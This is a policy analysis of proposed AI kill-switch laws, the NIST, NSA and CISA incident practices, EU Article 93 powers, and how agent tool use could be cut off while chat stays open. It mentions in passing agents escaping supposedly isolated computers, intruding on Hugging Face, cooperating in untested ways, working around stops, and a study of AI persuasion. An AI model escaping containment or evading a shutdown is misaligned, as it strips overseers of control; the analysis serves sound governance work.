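By late November the House had not passed the bill. Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session between the election and the start of the next Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January.

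### The AI Emergency Button Act and other bills

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, instead asked the Senate on 16 September to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if one senator objects. Stanciuc (2026) had reported the day before, in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, that senators did not expect any of the AI bills then before them to advance. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected to Kennedy's request, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

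Kennedy's bill would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch. The company, not the government, would decide when to use it. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* described the switch as a way for AI developers to shut down agents that got out of control. By these accounts, the duty would fall on the seller of the model, so the bill would not cover banks or other counterparties.

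Paul feared that such an open-ended duty would affect search engines and medical software, and he asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into programs that analyse prescriptions. He proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. Lieu's revenue and computing thresholds would address much of Paul's objection. Kennedy's version avoids the risk of government misuse, but leaves the decision with the company that loses money by using the switch. OpenAI's staff let a suspicious test run continue in June 2026, even though only research was at stake.

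Several other bills would give the government some power over models. Under the Frontier Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Secretary could act before any incident, whereas Lieu's bill requires one. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models for review before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. That review would not help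 with an agent that starts misbehaving months after release.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, announced on 9 September, includes no power to stop AI agents, but it might do more to enable an industry-wide cutoff. It would have NIST write guidelines on how organisations can find the agents they run, verify who built them and monitor what they do. Payment companies and websites would need that kind of record to block agents without also blocking people.

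The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities in Congress to push for AI legislation and sees bipartisan interest in some areas, but it warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

### The NIST, NSA and CISA practices

In October 2026, while Congress debated, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling agents that do things nobody told them to do. The agencies call them "super intelligence (SI) agents" because US federal documents have used "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" since an executive order in 2026.

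For network access, the agencies recommend a strict allowlist where possible and a monitored gateway for whatever access an agent still needs. They say developers should build ways to block, contain or terminate agents rapidly after an incident or near-miss. Developers should also write a policy that matches defined scenarios to planned responses, and build systems that enforce it automatically. In September, OpenAI's staff were unsure whether anyone should stop a run by hand, which such a policy would have settled. The agencies also recommend drills.

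Another practice is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume. OpenAI did something similar before its restart on 1 October. Lieu's bill does not specify what a company must show before restarting a system that DHS has ordered it to stop.

The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They say the practices "may also apply" to those who deploy such agents. A bank with a customer-service agent could therefore use the advice, but the agencies did not design it for the bank's circumstances.

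Reflecting this focus, none of the agencies' ten technical controls deals specifically with revoking an agent's tokens. The agencies list credential management among the security practices that organisations should already follow, and they recommend giving agents access only to what a task requires. That may be enough in a research cluster, but a released agent may hold tokens from a dozen services. NIST and CISA's September guidance on tokens fills some of this gap, but it barely discusses agents.

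One of the ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties, and the agencies want developers to set up a channel for third parties to report incidents. But a victim may not know whom to tell. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion without knowing that the agents were OpenAI's. The practices also give the victim no right to demand a stop.

The definitions create another gap. An "SI control incident" requires uninstructed actions, and the agencies treat an agent that follows a hacker's hidden instructions as instructed. If criminals hijacked thousands of shopping agents this way, the agencies' definitions would make it an ordinary cybersecurity incident, although the same allowlists and blocking mechanisms would help stop it.

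### The European Commission's power over models

The European Union has a binding power of the kind Congress is still debating. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026.

Under Article 93 of the act, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The act calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that fails to carry them out up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

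If the Commission restricted a model, European users could lose access to it for conversation as well as for agents. The power to require risk reduction is more flexible, and the Commission could argue that it covers telling a provider to disable the tools it hosts. But the Commission can use this power only after its own evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a risk at EU level. Such an evaluation could easily take weeks, so the power is better suited to a known, lasting defect than to an agent that is already deleting databases.

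Article 93 applies to the provider of the model, so it does not let the Commission order a hotel platform to revoke tokens or a bank to decline agents' payments. Once the act's rules for high-risk AI systems take effect, those systems, which include some used in hiring, must also have a "stop" button or similar procedure. This lets the person overseeing a system halt it, but it doesn't let a public authority halt many systems.

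### Who may order a stop

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies decide who may halt a running system, argues that the phrase "kill switch" makes an institutional question sound like an engineering one. The law has to settle what people can interrupt, who may do it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts in the decision.

An escalator is the simplest case, because anyone may press the red button and the danger is usually obvious. Even so, in February 2026 riders at a station near Boston passed a man trapped in an escalator for more than 20 minutes without pressing the button, and he later died. Pressing it without cause can also injure people. Chemical plants are harder to stop because operators must shut them down in sequence, and railways are harder because a stop in one place affects trains elsewhere. AI agents add the problems that many parties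 share control over them, so activity stopped at one point may continue at another, and that the agent may work around the stop.

Perez had two language models from different developers independently classify about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, and kept 1,213 of them. In roughly 80%, nobody had stopped the system. Where somebody could have stopped it, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents. The 80% probably overstates how often AI systems in general go unstopped, because a stop that prevented harm would rarely appear in a record of harms. The result for agents still suggests that a new legal power would achieve little unless companies also built the means to obey it, which Lieu's bill and the NIST, NSA and CISA practices address.

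In a survey of 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, Perez found only seven with binding requirements on stopping. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to resume. He proposes that the law require a working means of stopping an agentic system at every point where it can be halted, and that governments have emergency authority to order a stop at the infrastructure layer. Supervisors and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence. His proposal would come closer than Lieu's bill to cutting off agents across the industry, because the duty would not rest on the model's developer alone. It would also give the government power over far more companies, and over much software that has nothing to do with the emergency.

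DHS would have trouble proving to so many companies that an order was genuine. It could telephone one developer and confirm the order with a known contact, but it could not do this with thousands of banks and websites. Some of DigiCert's customers mistook its revocation notice for a scam. Obeying a false order would be worse than ignoring a real one, since an impostor could shut down a competitor's agents or a hospital's. Lieu's bill has no procedure for checking an order.

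The government could sign each order digitally, much as operators of AI agents can sign requests with Web Bot Auth, and a hotel platform could check the signature before revoking anything. Each order would also need a number and an expiry time, or somebody could resend a genuine order from the previous month and cut everyone off again. An order lifting the cut-off would need a signature too, because otherwise an attacker could forge one and restart the agents.

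### Withdrawing an agent's legal authority

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) make a complementary proposal in *Law at the Speed of AI*. They argue that technical controls can limit what an agent reaches but cannot settle under whose authority it acts or who is accountable for it. They propose a register that ties every agent to an identified person or company. Each agent would also carry machine-readable legal terms, which software would check every time it acted. They call revoking an agent's authority a "legal kill switch".

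In the Lisbon booking, the register might show at 14:10 that the travel agent's authority had ended. A hotel platform that checked at 14:11 would refuse the booking, whichever model or token the agent was using. The platform would have a reason to check, because otherwise it might be unable to hold the traveller to the booking. Under Perez's proposal, a public authority would order the platform to stop dealing with the agent. With the register, the platform would refuse the booking for its own protection, and a government might need to order only whoever ran the register to act.

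The system would work only if most businesses refused unregistered agents, and Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits. They also leave open its legislative basis and how it would be tested in practice. For now, their argument is stronger as a warning to company directors. They argue that a responsible director could not approve an agent that might act at scale without human review unless the company could limit and revoke the agent's authority.

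Courts may soon clarify what precautions the law already requires. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. A judgment could change how developers prepare for an emergency, but the state sued four months after the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Whom governments could order today

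| Jurisdiction | Whom the government could order | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | AI developers, through export controls | The June 2026 order concerned access by foreign nationals |
| United States | Banks, exchanges, websites and other companies, through sanctions | Only dealings with listed parties, over a threat from abroad |
| United States | Stablecoin issuers, through a court | Only the addresses in the order |
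| European Union | Providers of general-purpose models | The model, not the services its agents use |
| Canada | Banks and payment companies, through an emergency order | Courts ruled against the government over the 2022 freezes |

South Korea also has a law that provides for an "emergency shutdown" of what it calls intelligent information services, according to Perez.

The export-control order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 is the strongest American precedent for acting against a developer, but its legal basis is uncertain because the government never stated it or published the order. An executive order signed ten days earlier, on 2 June, set up a voluntary scheme for giving government testers access to new models and expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing or approval. Neither order mentions agents' tools. An American developer that received another export-control order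 like the first could again comply by withdrawing the whole model.

The US government can currently only ask for a cut-off at most of the links in the Lisbon booking. It has no law designed to let it order cloud providers to block agents' traffic, identity providers to revoke agents' tokens, or card networks to decline every payment made with an agent's token. To order any of these, it would have to stretch an existing law, and a company could challenge that in court. The Commission is in the same position towards those companies under Article 93.

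Governments can sometimes get companies to cooperate just by asking. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, although it did so under protest and, by Perez's account, had only voluntary agreements with the government. But that request involved one company and an unreleased product. A government that wanted card networks, cloud providers and websites to refuse agents in the same hour would have to persuade each of them separately, and some would first want to know who would cover their customers' losses.

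## Can agent action be cut off while chat stays available?

Even if a government persuaded every AI developer to stop its agents, it would still have to tell them what to switch off. That depends on the set-up, because a developer can switch off tools that run on its own servers but not tools that run on a customer's computer.

### A chat app with the developer's own tools

Suppose the Lisbon traveller uses a chat app that can search the web, run code and read their email, with every tool on the developer's servers. The model may search several times before the traveller sees an answer. Anthropic offers web search and code execution to businesses, and its servers limit how many rounds of these can run before the process pauses, according to its *How tool use works*.

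A developer could switch a tool off for everyone, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's browsing in 2023, or lower the limit on rounds so that the model could look something up once but not pursue a long task. The traveller could still ask which parts of Lisbon are quiet at night, or have the model write a message to a hotel for the traveller to send.

Many people would notice if chat lost its tools. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and outside economists, found that 21.9% of ChatGPT's turns (a user's message and the response to it) used at least one external tool in the week before 11 June 2026. Without tools, most of these users would probably still have received an answer, but a less current one.

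### A business that runs its own tools

If a travel agency builds its own booking agent and reaches the model through the developer's API, the agency's own program searches for rooms and books them. Anthropic tells customers that the model "never runs anything on its own" and receives only their description of a tool and the results. Similarly, according to Google Cloud's *Client function tools*, such tools always run on the customer's side, and the agent waits for the customer's program to respond.

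The developer could refuse the agency's requests that include tools and still answer plain questions from its staff. Also refusing requests that return a tool's result would stop agents partway through a task. If the agency's program booked a room at 13:59 and the refusals began at 14:00, the room would stay booked, but the model could not choose the next step.

Cutting off only agents is difficult because the developer has never seen the software that decides whether to act on the model's text. If the developer refuses every request that includes tools, it will also stop some programs that do nothing outside the conversation. For example, a business may define a tool only to get answers in a fixed format, such as a name, a date and a number of guests taken from a customer's email. To the developer, such a request looks much like one from an agent.

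The refusal would also not stop agents that act on the model's ordinary replies. Anthropic advises customers to use a tool call instead of extracting decisions from free text, but an agency whose tool calls had stopped working might accept the less reliable method.

According to SaaStr, the chief operating officer of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models, said some companies use a leading model to plan a task and a smaller, cheaper one to make the tool calls. The leading model's developer may then receive a question with no tools attached and return a plan that another company's model carries out.

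These cases are common, since Anthropic says customers' own tools make up "the vast majority" of its tool-use traffic. The agency can stop the agent more easily than the developer can, because it knows which program makes the bookings. Developers' contracts could require customers to stop acting automatically on a model's output when told to. Most businesses would probably comply to avoid losing access to the model. But the developer could not easily check whether they had, and someone running a harmful agent would ignore the clause.

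### An open-weight model on private hardware

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with a suitable computer can run a copy. If the travel agency runs one on its own server, the developer receives no requests to refuse, and both the agent and the chat keep working. Only the other parties to a booking, such as the hotel platform, the network provider and the bank, can still block the agent's actions.

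The size of this gap depends on how good open-weight models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, using an index that combines many tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that the lag on hacking ability alone was six to seven months in October.

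The gap may be widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Chinese developers could fall up to nine months behind because the United States has further restricted their access to chips and American companies have made it harder to use their models' output to train new ones.

Because open-weight models trail closed ones by three to nine months, a cutoff by the developers of closed models would work best against a new danger. If a model released last week can break into systems that no earlier model could, open-weight models probably can't do it yet. But if the lag in hacking ability stays at six to seven months, open-weight models will match the July 2026 level of closed models in early 2027, so the protection is temporary.

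A cutoff would be much less effective against harm that needs only ordinary skill, such as making thousands of false bookings. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged two open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. The research firm RedMonk thinks open-weight models became good enough for practical work between April and July 2026, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. A business that lost its agent's usual model could therefore switch to an open one.

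However, few people can run the best open-weight models at home. RedMonk considers Kimi K3 too large to run locally in practice, so most users have to rent it from a hosting company. One such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) a day. Cloutier and colleagues point out that this is twice the volume OpenAI's API handled at the end of March.

Hosting companies, like developers, could refuse requests that include tools, and an order that covered them would reach many more agents. It would still miss smaller models on private machines and any organisation with enough computers of its own. The smaller models may matter most because businesses are choosing them for tool calls.

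### Where to draw the line

Closing the products sold as agents and leaving the chat products open would not cleanly separate agent action from chat, although it would be the simplest rule to understand and quick for a developer to apply. Johnston and colleagues found that only 60.3% of turns in Codex, OpenAI's agent product, used a tool. Closing Codex would therefore end many plain conversations, while ChatGPT would still use tools in more than a fifth of its turns. The researchers call tool use "an imperfect proxy" for whether an AI is acting as an agent, because some tools only support a conversation and some agent work needs few tools.

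A second possible test is whether a tool changes anything outside the conversation. Under this test, agents could still search but not make purchases. Stein has already sorted 177,000 tools in roughly this way. But many tools can both read information and act. By February 2026, half of all downloads in Stein's data were of general-purpose tools, such as browsers, and 94% of those were of tools that could act. An agent can use the same browser tool to read a room's price and then book the room. Blocking the browser would therefore also stop the agent from reading prices with it, and allowing it would let the agent keep booking.

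The rule could instead require a person to act before a model's output has any effect on the world. This is closest to what "chat-only" means, and people could still use a model's draft by sending it themselves. A developer can enforce this in its own app but not in the travel agency's software. People may also approve whatever the screen shows them, and then the rule would add little protection.

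Developers could also limit how many steps the model takes for each message from a person. This would stop long unattended tasks and is easy to measure. But it would also interrupt harmless research, and it would not prevent harm done in a single step, such as deleting a database.

For tools on the developer's own servers, requiring a person to act is the best rule, with the test of whether anything changes outside used to sort the doubtful features:

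| Feature | Could stay with chat | Should go with agents | Cost of losing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Searching a stored copy of the web | Opening live pages | Out-of-date answers |
| Code execution | Calculations on an isolated computer with no network | Code that can reach the internet or the user's machine | No calculations, charts or file conversion |
| Memory | Reading notes saved before the cutoff | Saving new notes that a later session could act on | Users repeat themselves |
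| File access | Reading a file the user uploads | Opening or editing files without being handed them | Users copy material by hand |
| Email | Writing a draft in the chat window | Saving it to the mailbox or sending it | A little copying and pasting |

Access to live web pages should count as agent action because opening a link can have an effect, such as confirming an order. A stored copy of the web, like the one OpenAI used when it restarted training in October, avoids much of this risk as long as agents can't reach anything outside it.

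Code execution is the hardest feature to classify as chat or agent action. Running a calculation on an isolated computer is harmless, but OpenAI's agents escaped from computers that were supposed to be isolated. A developer that doubted its own isolation would have to switch code execution off for everyone, including chat users who only want a chart.

Software that saves an email draft to the user's mailbox needs access to that mailbox, and the permission that lets it save a draft may also let it send one, even if a person is meant to press "send". Leaving the draft in the chat window avoids this problem.

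No developer could work all of this out in the first hour of an emergency. It would be safer to switch off every tool first and then restore the ones in the table's second column, starting with search over stored pages.

### What people would lose

Cutting off agents but keeping chat would mostly disrupt businesses. Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of people using ChatGPT or Codex on personal accounts had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3% of those on business accounts. Codex produced 63.3% of output tokens on business accounts and 16.5% on personal accounts.

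The agent share looks larger still on OpenRouter. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) found in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* that exchanges ending with the model calling a tool made up 8.5% of all tokens on OpenRouter in September 2025 and 76.8% a year later. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's tokens, and its customers may not be typical.

Token counts also overstate how many tasks would stop, because agents use so many tokens per request. In a sample taken between June and October 2026, agent and coding tasks used about two thirds of the tokens on OpenRouter. An average agent request used about 48,000 tokens and a coding request 61,000, compared with about 9,500 for other requests. By these figures, agent and coding tasks made up only about a quarter of requests.

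Programmers would be the largest group affected, but other professions are starting to depend on agents too. OpenAI, which sells Codex, reported that between February and the summer of 2026 the number of weekly Codex users at its business customers grew 108-fold in legal jobs and 41-fold in both sales and recruiting. Such large multiples usually mean that the starting numbers were small.

If agents were cut off, people at a keyboard could often finish the job in chat, with more time and effort. Anthropic (2026) compared how people write blog posts and articles with its products. The median conversation in its chat and office products took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in its coding agent, Claude Code, had a single human prompt. But a company whose agent sorts loan applications overnight would have nobody at the keyboard to take over.

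Defenders would lose tools too. When Hugging Face was under attack in July, it asked leading closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests, according to @IT. The company then turned to the open-weight model GLM. A cutoff that included hosting companies might have taken away part of that help.

### Plans for working without agents

Banks have done more than most to prepare for losing their agents. All the major US banks use AI agents, for example in payments and wealth management, according to Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*. Several are reviewing "kill switches" that would disconnect a faulty agent and identify any processes it had created. Banks are also testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews.

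The evidence on backups comes from one unnamed source, who gave no results from the tests. The banks also seem to be preparing for one of their own agents to fail, which is an easier problem than an industry-wide cutoff. If one fraud-detection agent fails, a bank could hand its work to another company's model, as Notion did when it moved customers' agents off Fable 5. In an industry-wide cutoff, the other company's agents would stop too, so the bank would need older software or trained staff on the same day as every other bank.

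Those staff may become harder to find. Borri and colleagues estimated each listed US company's exposure to agents by how closely its share price moved with the growth of agent use. Companies that were one standard deviation more exposed had 2.11% lower growth in job adverts over the next six months, and the difference was concentrated in non-senior positions. The effect is modest, and adverts are only a rough guide to how many people a company employs. But if companies hire fewer junior staff because agents do their work, fewer people will know how to do it by hand.

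A company can find out by practising. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends "stand-down drills", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and then checks that they have stopped working and can no longer reach any system. It also recommends drills for agents that work together, since OpenAI's agents cooperated in July in ways that tests of single agents could have missed. As part of the drill, a bank could also run its loan department without the agents for an afternoon.

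### Acting through people

A model without tools can still affect the world if people do what it suggests. An employee might run a chatbot's commands on a company server without understanding them. A chatbot might also persuade people to do something they would otherwise have refused.

The best evidence on this comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a June 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities. It covers four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed a topic by text with a person or an AI, and rated the position again. A control group chatted about something unrelated. In the first experiment, the conversations meant to persuade participants had a median length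 of 14 minutes.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research | 4.6 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them. The AI still led by 4.1 points.

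In the fourth experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers who had worked for a firm that raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

These results show that text alone can change what people think and, at least in small ways, what they do. They don't show that a chatbot could get a bank employee to move a customer's savings. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is an easy request, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade, so the study measured its ability to persuade, not its tendency to try unprompted. The AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. But an emergency might be over before the effects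 fade, and people who followed bad advice could not always undo what they had done.

The main reply to the objection is that a person takes time to act and can refuse. An agent with a payment tool can make a purchase in seconds, while a chatbot has to wait for someone to open a conversation, read the reply and act on it. Among participants who had opposed the policy before talking to the AI, 48% ended up supporting it, so more than half did not. The person's bank, employer and colleagues can also object. Without tools, the model can reply only to people who message it, so it cannot choose whom to contact.

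That reply is strong for a single conversation but weaker for a product with more than a billion weekly users, since a model can hold millions of conversations at once. If a faulty model gave the same dangerous advice to a million people, 10,000 would follow it even at a rate of 1%. People also have to notice that something is wrong before they can refuse. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and whether people felt it had lied to them or made things up.

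So limiting a harmful model to chat would slow it down but not make it harmless. If its advice were itself dangerous, the developer would have to withdraw the whole model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

In less severe emergencies, a developer could take the milder step of limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies. In the study, the AI wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in 95 seconds. When limited to similar lengths and speeds, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. With this limit, though, a traveller asking about Lisbon would wait a minute and a half for each short answer.
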